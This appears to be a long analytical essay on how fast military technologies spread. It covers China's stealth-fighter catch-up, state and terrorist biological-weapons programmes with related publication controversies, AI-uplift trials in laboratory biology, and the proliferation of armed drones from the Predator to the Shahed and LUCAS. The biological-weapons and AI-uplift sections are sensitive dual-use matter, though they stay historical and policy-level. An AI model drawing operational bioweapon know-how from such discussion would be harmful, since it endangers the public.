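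Germany nevertheless had comparable ships within three to five years. By 1910–11 German companies were making modern turbines without foreign partners, and six inches of armour from the Krupp foundries protected about as well as eight inches of British armour. At Jutland in 1916, according to the article, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets. Hit rates also depend on crews and visibility, so this is only rough evidence that the equipment was equal.

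China had many more advantages. Its defence spending rose about tenfold between 1991 and 2017. Chinese hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained the F-117 that came down in Serbia in 1999, recruited former engineers from Western aerospace companies and built the Russian Su-27 fighter under licence. Much of the theory was already public. In a 1962 journal article, a Soviet physicist had explained how to reduce radar reflections, as Gilli and Gilli note in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019).

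China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and commissioned the J-20 about twenty years later. The United States had also needed about twenty years for the F-22, so coming second doesn't seem to have saved China any time. Features on its sides and rear made the early J-20 easier to detect than the F-22, and so did its canards, small wings in front of the main ones that help to stabilise an aircraft but add to its radar echo from the front. Gilli and Gilli suspect that the designers accepted canards because their flight-control software could not have handled a stealthier shape.

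China's financial savings were modest. The article estimates that each J-20 cost $100–120 million and each F-22 $143 million. It puts China's saving at 14–20%, but those prices imply 16–30%, or a follower-to-leader cost ratio of 0.70–0.84. These estimates are per aircraft, so they probably leave out most of the research costs that a copyist hopes to avoid. Lower Chinese wages could also account for part of the difference.

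### The engine problem

China's worst difficulty was the engine. A turbofan compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to drive a turbine, which turns the compressor and the fan. Hotter gas gives more thrust from an engine of the same size, but in a modern fighter engine the gas is hotter than the melting point of the turbine blades. Manufacturers cast each blade as a single crystal of nickel alloy, because hot metal tends to fail at the boundaries between crystals. They also give the blade a heat-resistant coating and internal channels for cooling air. An error of a tenth of a millimetre in the clearances around the moving parts can matter.

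Learning how to heat and cool the metal during casting takes years of making blades, running engines and finding out why they failed. Only a handful of companies can make such engines.

China tried nearly every way around the problem. It had access to Rolls-Royce turbofans from the 1970s and later to Russian ones, and it spent about $22 billion on a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015. Even so, at one point the Chinese engines in its copy of the Su-27 reportedly needed an overhaul every thirty hours of flight, compared with every four hundred for the Russian aircraft. The WS-15, the engine intended for the J-20, exploded during a ground test in 2015, and in 2018 an anonymous source said the engineers still hadn't found the main cause of its problems.

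The J-20 therefore entered service with weaker engines. Unlike the F-22, it could not supercruise, which means flying faster than sound for long periods without an afterburner. Afterburners burn extra fuel in the exhaust and empty the tanks quickly.

### Objections to the comparison

Robert Farley, a scholar of military technology, accepted much of the argument but doubted the two cases were comparable. In The Diplomat (2019), he pointed out that the *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth needed new research. Japan and the United States had thought of such a ship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. Farley proposed precision-guided weapons as a closer modern equivalent, and China seems to have mastered those better than stealth. If he is right, Germany may have caught up faster because it was copying an easier kind of invention, and a century of growing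 complexity would explain less of the difference.

Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat that the F-22 was also an improvement on earlier aircraft. Its stealth developed from the F-117's, and its engine from those of the F-15 and F-16. They added that warships were the most complex weapons of their day, and that the *Dreadnought* depended on components that were barely mature. They are fairly convincing about the F-22. But two cases are too few to determine how much of China's delay came from complexity and how much from the kind of invention it was copying.

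Farley's complaint that they leave out export controls is harder to answer, and their own history of the German navy supports it. A British company set up a turbine factory in Germany, and the German navy was able to buy the best British rangefinder and test its own against it. No American company may sell China an F-22 engine. China stole far more than Germany did, but Germany could openly buy some of the equipment it was worst at making. Farley suspects that this kind of lawful cooperation spreads military technology better than cyber-espionage does.

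He also observed that many dangerous weapons are much easier to copy than a stealth fighter. In his view, whether a country has cruise missiles, chemical weapons or even nuclear weapons depends mostly on whether its government chooses to spend money on them. Germany and Japan, for example, are widely thought to be able to build nuclear weapons but have chosen not to.

### China's stealth fighters in 2026

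China's progress since 2019 is a harder test of the argument. In 2020 its air force had about 50 J-20s and received about 20 more a year, according to *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. By mid-2025 around 300 had entered service, and by the end of that year production had reportedly reached about 120 a year. The aviation writer Andreas Rupprecht suggests that China had received about 500 by mid-2026, according to UA.News' *Китай уперше показав у польоті стелс-винищувач J-20A*. The US Air Force has 180 F-22s and uses 32 of them mainly for testing and training, according to The Aviationist (2025). It also flies the F-35, so comparing only J-20s and F-22s exaggerates China's position. The Chinese figures are outsiders' estimates, and they don't always agree.

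China has a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, which made it only the second country with two types, according to Defense News' *China unveils J-35A and other new fighters at Zhuhai Airshow* (2024). In 2025, China flew at least two prototypes of a still more advanced generation. RUSI considers the early J-20s relatively immature but the current J-20A technologically mature. It also reports that experienced former Western aircrew have been training Chinese pilots. Hiring them gives China tacit knowledge that it couldn't get by stealing computer files.

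China's engines are still behind. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports that J-20As that rehearsed for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026 had engines from the older WS-10 family. A prototype reportedly flew with two of the newer WS-15s in 2023, but it is unclear how many aircraft in service have them. Newdick thinks the WS-15 may still have problems, or the air force may consider the latest WS-10 powerful enough. The best WS-10s reportedly produce 32,000–35,000 pounds of thrust, and the goal for the WS-15 was 40,000.

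A commentator in *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A* (Global Times, 2026) claims that the J-20 can already supercruise on Chinese engines. The Global Times is a state newspaper, and no independent source has confirmed the claim. The J-35A also lacked its intended engine when China showed it in 2024.

Gilli and Gilli argued that China couldn't catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, and the record supports them at least on time. Nine years after the J-20 entered service, it is still unclear whether the engine meant for it is in regular use. But they never claimed that China would fail, and anyone who read their article as a forecast of lasting American superiority would have underestimated China. The country took twenty years to acquire experience that now speeds up its other programmes, and RUSI expects the J-35A to borrow from the J-20's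 electronics and weapons systems. Nobody outside the two governments can say how close the J-20A comes to the F-22 in stealth, and the two aircraft have never fought each other.

### Why the lead lasted, and why software is different

The US government was the F-22's only customer. It paid for its development and could classify the results, and Congress banned exports even to allies. The United States does sell the F-35 to allies, but buying it doesn't enable them to design and build one alone. There is also no civilian demand for an aircraft that radar can barely detect, so there was no commercial copying of the kind Horowitz expected to spread AI.

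The American lead probably lasted more because skill was concentrated in a few firms than because of secrecy, which failed repeatedly. The lack of a civilian market can't fully explain it, since few companies can make good jet engines even though airlines buy them in large numbers. The most advanced chip-making equipment also has a civilian market and few capable makers.

Most software has little of this protection. It has a huge civilian market, and every large country has people who can write it. But Gilli and Gilli reject the common claim that software is easy to imitate. In War on the Rocks, they stress that tiny mistakes can make a modern weapon system fail, and they consider a fighter's code one of its hardest parts to develop.

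But that code works only with a particular airframe, engines and sensors, so a stolen copy of the F-22's flight-control software could not fly a J-20. A stolen program written for ordinary computers would run on the thief's computers, however hard it was to write. Gilli and Gilli also expected militaries to struggle to integrate AI into their weapons, and they may be right even if the AI model itself is easy to obtain.

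As far as is publicly known, no non-state group has had a stealth fighter in the 43 years since the F-117 became operational. Such a group could not build one, since even rich states with aircraft industries have struggled to, and the governments that make them don't sell them to armed groups. A captured one would be of little use for long, because it would need a runway, a trained pilot, spare parts and technicians able to repair its coating, and an opposing air force could find and bomb the runway. A group would also have little reason to want one, because it can attack a city or a base from the air with far cheaper weapons.

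## Biological weapons: published science and scarce laboratory skill

Biological weapons use living organisms, or poisons that some organisms make, to harm people, animals or crops. Making them requires no enriched uranium or jet engines, and much of the science behind them is in medical journals. No state had them to itself for long. The Soviet Union and Japan began programmes between the world wars, and Britain and the United States followed during the Second World War.

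President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had argued to officials that the United States, which already had nuclear weapons, was pioneering a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. If the United States stopped, those countries would have no leading programme to learn from. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned these weapons internationally but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme.

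### The Soviet programme

In 1974 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian network of institutes and factories that developed biological weapons. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain and described a programme ten times larger than Western governments had suspected.

Even with those resources, Soviet scientists had trouble reproducing a weapon from one of their own sites at another. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, describes how a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan took five years to produce an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute had already designed. The plant had samples and extensive written instructions, but its staff could not fill the gaps in the instructions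 until a team from the institute came to work with them. Adapting the process to local equipment, conditions and skills took another three years, and the result still differed from the original. The factory that was to produce a Soviet smallpox weapon also needed the designers on site.

A foreign state trying to copy a weapons programme could hardly hope for more help than Stepnogorsk had. MacKenzie and Spinardi had made a similar argument about tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design, but Ouagrham-Gormley goes further and divides this knowledge by who holds it. Some belongs to individuals, who may not realise that what they do matters. Some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. How an organisation arranges its work also affects whether people learn from one another. On this view, hiring one expert would not be enough to reproduce a programme.

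The five years were for industrial-scale production, which a terrorist group wouldn't need. Stepnogorsk is therefore better evidence of what a state must do to build an arsenal than of the minimum a small group would have to do.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse and later decided the group should bring it about. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive that any non-state group is known to have had. The group was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had pursued doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

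Aum's programme nevertheless failed. In 1990 members sprayed large volumes of what they hoped was botulinum toxin from trucks near the Japanese parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody appears to have fallen ill. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning. In 1993 the group released what it hoped was anthrax from a building in a residential area. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the group's chemical attack on the Tokyo subway two years later. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never had a dangerous strain of either organism.

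Aum's chemical weapons did work. Its two attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in 1994 and 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The same group, with the same money and leaders, failed with biological weapons, so a general lack of competence can't fully explain that failure.

Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study based on interviews with former leaders, some of them on death row. Presenting the study, Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while someone with the right training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. The project required bacteria, but Aum's chief biologist had trained on viruses.

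Aum's way of running its programme made this worse. Senior members worked on the weapons themselves and often exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Secrecy limited the group's access to people with the right skills, and fear of the police repeatedly interrupted the work. When the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, Aum expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know about.

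These findings fit Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about state programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012). She found that problems of skill and organisation held back Aum and the small South African programme much as they had held back larger programmes. Secrecy made these problems worse by restricting the flow of knowledge, because staff learn best by working together and a covert programme has to keep them apart to avoid discovery.

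She expects even experts in a future group to struggle without a functioning team around them. Danzig and his colleagues put more weight on persistence, which they considered key to Aum's eventual success with sarin, as Fox News' *Study* reported. Aum had years for trial and error because the police were slow to act. Bleek also thinks bungling explains as much of the biological failure as the inherent difficulty, so a more careful group might get further. Aum's record can't settle the disagreement, because the group had the wrong specialist, poor management and repeated interruptions, and any of these might have been enough to stop its biological work.

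Other non-state attacks with biological agents have done more harm. In 1984, more than forty years after Japan used biological weapons in China, members of a religious commune in Oregon made about 750 people ill by contaminating restaurant food, though nobody died. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before trial. If the FBI was right, the most lethal of these attacks came from someone who had acquired, at government expense, the skill that Aum lacked.

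### Poliovirus, 2002

While these programmes were struggling with laboratory work, biologists were publishing more of the science. In July 2002 a team led by Eckard Wimmer at Stony Brook University in New York reported in *Science* that it had made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, without starting from a natural sample. The work took about three years, and the Pentagon paid for it. Wimmer said he wanted to warn people that this had become possible.

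The geneticist Craig Venter called the 2002 synthesis of poliovirus irresponsible, and several members of Congress proposed a resolution criticising the journal Science for publishing it. The synthesis had taken three years. In 2003 Venter's institute built a smaller virus, which infects only bacteria, in two weeks. The institute used a different method, so the comparison doesn't show how much time the poliovirus paper saved, but three years was clearly no guide to how long such work would take in future.

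No binding rule followed the polio paper. In February 2003 a group of journal editors announced that they would change or reject a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefit. In 2004 the US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The polio paper was only one reason for these steps, because the 2001 anthrax letters and an earlier Australian experiment with a mouse virus had also worried officials.

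### Bird flu, 2011–12

The board faced its hardest case in 2011, after Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately found that altered H5N1 bird flu viruses could spread between mammals. Their findings suggested that bird flu might one day spread easily among people. In December the board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Critics feared both an accident and deliberate misuse. The researchers replied that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses.

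In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. Nobody could find a practical way to give the full results only to people who needed them. A World Health Organization meeting favoured publication, and in March the board reversed its advice after seeing revised manuscripts. It backed publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper to the American journal. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

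The board had become involved only after the experiments were finished and Fouchier had described his results at a conference, so it was trying to control information that other scientists partly knew. The US government's next rule applied earlier in the process. From March 2012, federal agencies had to review the research they funded on 15 listed agents, and a 2014 policy gave a similar duty to universities and other institutions that took federal money. The government also paused funding for some of the riskiest experiments in 2014, and replaced the pause with a special review in 2017. Most of these controls depended on federal funding, and they didn't reach a privately financed laboratory abroad.

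### Horsepox, 2018

The next dispute concerned such a laboratory. In January 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans published a paper on how they had recreated horsepox, a virus that nobody had found in the wild since the 1980s. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company hoping to develop a smallpox vaccine, funded the work at the University of Alberta in Canada. Horsepox wasn't among the 15 agents on the US list, but it is related to the smallpox virus.

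In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018) objected that the paper made it easier to recreate smallpox and that its benefits did not justify this. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz (2018) found the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the business case weaker still. Noyce and Evans (2018) accepted in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that their work was relevant to smallpox, but argued that guarding the remaining samples in Russia and the United States could no longer keep a virus out of reach, as the poliovirus experiment had already shown.

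Others thought the paper changed less than its critics feared. In *Synthetic viruses*, Thiel (2018), the journal's academic editor for the paper, saw no major change in the likelihood that smallpox would return. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018) noted that much of the information was already in print. In their corrected text, they judged that publication might help only people who were already experienced. This would not be very reassuring if the main threat came from an expert insider, as the FBI believed it had in 2001.

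The dispute did not itself lead to a new rule. The World Health Organization already restricted who could make or hold smallpox DNA, and many companies that sell synthetic DNA were already checking orders under voluntary US guidance issued in 2010. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders and customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy.

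Editors have also lost some of the control they claimed in 2003, because many biologists now post papers on preprint servers before journal review. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (2026) counts fewer than 25 countries with formal policies on dual-use research of this kind. In February 2026 more than 100 researchers backed limits on access to certain infectious-disease data that could help AI systems design deadly viruses, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Such limits can work only for data that is not already on the open web.

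### Whether AI can replace laboratory skill

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could also spread this knowledge. Unlike a published paper, a chatbot can answer a beginner's questions and suggest why an experiment went wrong. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, argues that such tools can substitute for knowledge that used to require decades of experience. Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees, arguing that even correct written instructions don't give a person practical skill, and that a beginner can't tell when the instructions are wrong.

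*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

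Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without AI (6.6%) completed it. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant across the full group. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without.

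So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. They therefore pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect and some harm, but makes a very large benefit unlikely. For the core sequence, the same analysis gave an estimate of about 1.3 times, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to just under 9%.

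Participants with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish. Their opinion of the models fell over the weeks, while participants without AI became more confident that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills by watching them done.

The trial gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory and did not ask them to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so someone starting from nothing would find the work harder. But the researchers tested only novices, and a trained scientist working outside their speciality, such as Aum's chief biologist, might benefit more from the same advice. A chatbot would have done little to stop Aum's leaders from exaggerating their results.

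In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Four of the task sets also had results from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat those experts on three. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could give.

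Bad advice may also explain part of the laboratory result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before they began the handwork. The original study counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials, of whom only 12 (about 21%) finished. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 started the handwork with a combination that could succeed, so the success rate at that stage may have been as high as 41%.

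On these figures, lack of manual skill was a smaller obstacle than it first seemed, though most people who started correctly still failed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several mistakes that misled participants, and suggest that future trials with more advanced models could find a larger benefit. Better models would weaken Ouagrham-Gormley's point about errors that beginners can't recognise, but not her points about handwork and organisation.

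Developers were already taking precautions with models that the trial's participants used. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5 that August. The trial doesn't show that the precautions were wrong, since it was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the models and both companies were acting under uncertainty.

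In November 2026 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of how well models interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. It reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but still had weaknesses. OpenAI designed the test to make its models more useful to scientists, and the test doesn't measure what a beginner could do with a model's help. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial comparable to Hong's with 2026 models, so it is still unknown whether their better advice would help more beginners finish the work.

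## Armed drones: from a US speciality to a consumer product

Armed drones have spread much further than stealth fighters or biological weapons, largely because most of what they require is for sale. An armed drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board that carries a weapon or is itself the weapon. In October 2001, the United States fired a missile from one in combat for the first time, in Afghanistan. That aircraft, the Predator, could circle for most of a day while its crew controlled it from the ground.

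Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020), in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, counted only three countries with armed drones before 2011: the United States, Britain and Israel. Another 18 obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Israel kept its programme secret for years and Britain bought its drones from the United States, so neither case clearly shows how long the American lead lasted. A better measure is probably the ten years or so between the Predator's first strike and China's arrival as a seller, after which a country could get armed drones without its own aircraft industry or American permission.

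### The market that the United States left to others

The United States could have supplied many of the new owners but mostly chose not to. One reason was the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement meant to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Its members promise to refuse almost all exports of "Category I" systems, which can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The category covers unmanned aircraft as well as missiles, and the larger American drones exceed the limit. Lawfare's *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones* describes drones as a "bolt-on" to rules written for missiles.

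The agreement isn't legally binding, and China has never joined. China says it follows the guidelines and that its export models fall just below the Category I limit, but it can choose its customers more freely than a member can. Of the 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, 11 bought them from China, while the United States exported them to one country, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Nine of China's 11 customers were not democracies when they first acquired the drones.

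CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* concluded that American restraint had not significantly slowed the spread, because buyers could go to China or Israel instead. E-International Relations argues that the 1987 agreement even helped China enter the market. Restraint may have worked better before 2011, when there were few other sellers. Afterwards the United States lost sales by holding back, and with them some influence over how the buyers used their drones.

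American officials noticed the problem and loosened export rules more than once. The Obama administration's 2015 policy was supposed to make exports easier. The first Trump administration then let companies sell armed drones directly to foreign governments and stopped classifying drones as armed just because they carried a laser to mark targets. Horowitz and Schwartz still expected American manufacturers to be disappointed, because the new policy did not clearly allow them to export long-range models such as the MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor.

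By then China was an established exporter. It delivered 220 drones to 16 countries in about a decade, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) figures cited in Penn Global's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*. Serbia and Pakistan said they would use their Chinese purchases to start their own drone programmes. Turkey also became a major seller, mainly of the Bayraktar TB2, a propeller-driven drone that carries small guided bombs. Turkey accounted for 14% of all drone transfers that SIPRI recorded from 2001 to 2023, including unarmed drones, compared with 13% for China, 28% for the United States and 34% for Israel.

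### Who acquires them

*Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) found that countries facing terrorism or territorial disputes were more likely to seek drones. Democracies and autocracies were also both more likely to develop armed drone programmes than governments that mixed the two systems. A country's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would obtain the most sophisticated drones.

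The Chinese sales changed this. In *Who's prone to drone?*, a later study covering 1994 to 2019, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) found that the type of government made no significant difference until 2010. From 2011 non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones, which the study attributes to China's exports removing an obstacle that had mattered more to non-democracies. States that wanted higher international status were also more likely to pursue them. Only 21 countries had armed drones by 2019, so these patterns come from a small group, but the timing fits the explanation well.

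Lawfare's essay, written before most of these sales, observed that only Israel, China and perhaps Iran had followed the United States in building advanced armed drones, and concluded that this was "not a story of rampant armed drone proliferation". That fairly described which countries made the drones, but it was a poor guide to how many would buy them. By the time New Lines Institute's *As Drones Proliferate, Authoritarian Regimes Profit* was published, more than 95 countries operated military drones, many of them unarmed, compared with 60 in 2010.

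### Islamic State's quadcopters

Meanwhile, the public could buy quadcopters, small drones with four rotors that hover by themselves and send live video to a phone or controller. Photographers and hobbyists bought them in large numbers, mostly from the Chinese company DJI. For around a thousand dollars, an armed group could buy a drone with stable flight, satellite navigation and a good camera, all of which had once required a military research programme.

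Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, at first used consumer drones to watch its enemies and film its own attacks. In early October 2016 one of its drones exploded in northern Iraq while Kurdish fighters were examining it, killing two of them and wounding two French soldiers. Later that month Iraqi forces began their offensive to retake Mosul, the group's largest city. By January 2017, when Islamic State announced a dedicated drone unit, its operators were regularly dropping grenade-sized bombs on Iraqi troops and vehicles.

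General Raymond Thomas, who then led US special operations forces, told a conference in May 2017 that on the worst day the Iraqi advance had almost stopped because 70 drones had been in the air over 24 hours, with as many as 12 overhead at once. American aircraft controlled the sky above Mosul throughout the battle, but their pilots could do little about drones the size of a large bird flying just above the rooftops. DJI programmed its drones not to fly over parts of Iraq and Syria, but determined users could get around the restriction. The Iraqi army adapted with jammers and gunfire and recaptured the city in July, though the drones had slowed the attackers and increased their casualties.

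These attacks came fifteen years after the Predator's first strike. But a Predator could hit a vehicle with a guided missile from several kilometres up, while a quadcopter could stay aloft for perhaps half an hour and drop an unguided bomb on whatever was directly below. The gap is shorter if drones supplied by a state sponsor count, since the Lebanese group Hezbollah reportedly sent Iranian drones loaded with explosives towards Israel in 2006.

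Other groups soon did much the same. In January 2018 rebels in Syria sent 13 home-made drones against two Russian bases. Mexican drug cartels and rebels in Myanmar have dropped bombs from commercial drones, and Hamas used them to disable Israeli observation posts at the start of its attack on 7 October 2023. None of these groups faced an engineering problem comparable to the one Aum Shinrikyo failed to solve with anthrax. They could practise with the finished product, and replacing a crashed drone cost little.

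### Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia have used small drones on a scale that no armed group could match. Their soldiers began with shop-bought quadcopters, then moved to first-person-view drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into a target. Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) cites reports that both countries could make as many as four million armed drones a year, from these small models to aircraft that carry heavy payloads. Scharre (2026), a defence analyst at CNAS, writes in Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* that drones now cause most Russian casualties, as artillery once did.

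Russia and Ukraine each try to jam the radio links between the other's pilots and their drones. In response, Ukraine has given many drones enough automatic guidance to cover the last few hundred metres alone if jamming breaks the link. It also makes long-range drones that can fly up to 600 miles without satellite navigation by comparing camera images with stored satellite images. Scharre expects other countries and armed groups to have similar drones soon. That seems likely, because the drones use ordinary commercial cameras and processors.

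### The Shahed-136 and its American copy

During its war with Iraq in the 1980s, Iran could not easily replace its American-made fighters, so it sought cheap aircraft and weapons it could build without foreign suppliers. It introduced its first drone, the Mohajer-1, in 1985 and the Ababil-1 a year later, both for watching Iraqi movements at the front. About a dozen more models followed, and Iran became a leading supplier of lethal drones to allied militias, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

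The Shahed-136 is a simple aircraft with a triangular wing, a small propeller engine and an explosive charge in its nose. A ground crew enters the target's coordinates before launch, and the drone flies there and explodes. It is slow and loud, but it can travel well over a thousand kilometres. Scharre gives its price as $35,000, or $7,000 on some recent estimates. At either price, Iran can launch dozens at a target and accept that most of them won't arrive.

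A non-state group appears to have received the design before any major power did. The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, displayed a version under their own name in March 2021. They had used other Iranian-designed drones against Saudi Arabia for years, and from late 2023 they attacked merchant ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles. They had a weapon that a state had designed for them, whereas Islamic State at Mosul had to improvise one from camera drones. New Lines Institute points out that such transfers let the supplier deny responsibility for an attack. But the Houthis are an unusual armed group, since they govern millions of people and have room for workshops and launch sites.

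Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukrainian cities in September 2022. Although it had inherited most of the Soviet arms industry, it bought these long-range attack drones from Iran, a country under heavy sanctions. Iran supplied thousands, and Russia has since built tens of thousands more from Iranian designs, many of them at a factory in Tatarstan. Unlike Libya, which bought a nuclear programme from Khan's network but couldn't run it, Russia already had the engineers and factories to turn a purchase into mass production within about two years, and it has since modified the design.

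The United States was next to copy the Shahed. An American official told The War Zone that the U.S. military "got hold of an Iranian Shahed" and reverse-engineered it with the help of American companies. SpektreWorks, a company in Arizona, first built a target drone, the FLM-136, so that American forces could practise defending against Shaheds. The FLM-136 had less range and a smaller payload than the Shahed. The company then revealed an attack version, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS), according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Uses Shahed-Class Strike Drone in First Combat Deployment*.

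On 3 December 2025 CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, announced its first squadron of LUCAS drones in the region, four months after the defence secretary ordered faster purchases of cheap drones. The squadron, which reportedly had about two dozen people, first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, in the opening strikes of the American war with Iran, according to Defense News' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026). Iran answered with waves of Shaheds, the drones LUCAS was copied from. Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran* (2026) describes the use of both in the same war.

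In this case the leading military power followed a much weaker one. The squadron was ready a little over three years after Russia's first Shahed attacks. Technical problems cannot have taken much of that time, since a small company was able to do the work, and American engineers could have designed such a drone decades earlier. Russia and Iran had shown that slow, inaccurate, expendable aircraft were worth having in large numbers. American planners had not believed this strongly enough to pay for one.

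### Scharre's case that the American lead is ending

Scharre argues that the United States can't expect drones and AI to give it the decades-long advantage that stealth did. Governments developed stealth in secret, while drones and AI come largely from companies that sell to everyone. His main evidence is the war with Iran from 28 February to 8 April 2026. The United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes and controlled the air. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, killed seven American service members and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. When Scharre wrote in June, Iran's government was still in power and still had a stranglehold on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

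Some of this evidence is about missiles rather than drones. A missile destroyed the most expensive aircraft on Zakaria's list, a $300 million radar plane of which the United States has only 15 left, and missiles also hit five refuelling aircraft. But drones made up about 71% of recorded strikes on the Gulf states in the first week, according to his *Iran and the new arithmetic of war*, and the United Arab Emirates reportedly detected 1,422 of them in eight days.

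Scharre's case is stronger on the cost of stopping Shaheds. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, more than 100 times the higher estimate for a Shahed and more than 500 times the lower one. This comparison slightly overstates the waste, because it is sensible to spend $4 million to save a $300 million aircraft. But defenders also run out of interceptors. Scharre says that the United States used roughly half of its Patriot missiles in the war and that replacing them will take years. Cheaper interceptors already exist, such as the Merops, which costs about $15,000. That is less than half the higher estimate for a Shahed but still twice the lower one.

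The United States has also struggled to make cheap drones. Replicator, a 2023 programme, aimed to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems but produced hundreds. The US Army is acquiring 50,000 drones, and Ukraine makes 80 times that number every year. The Pentagon now plans to spend over $1 billion on 340,000 drones by 2027. Scharre blames a procurement system built around small numbers of superb weapons, and a civilian market that the Chinese company DJI dominates. The US military doesn't want to depend on a Chinese supplier, so it pays far more for American drones, which often still contain Chinese parts.

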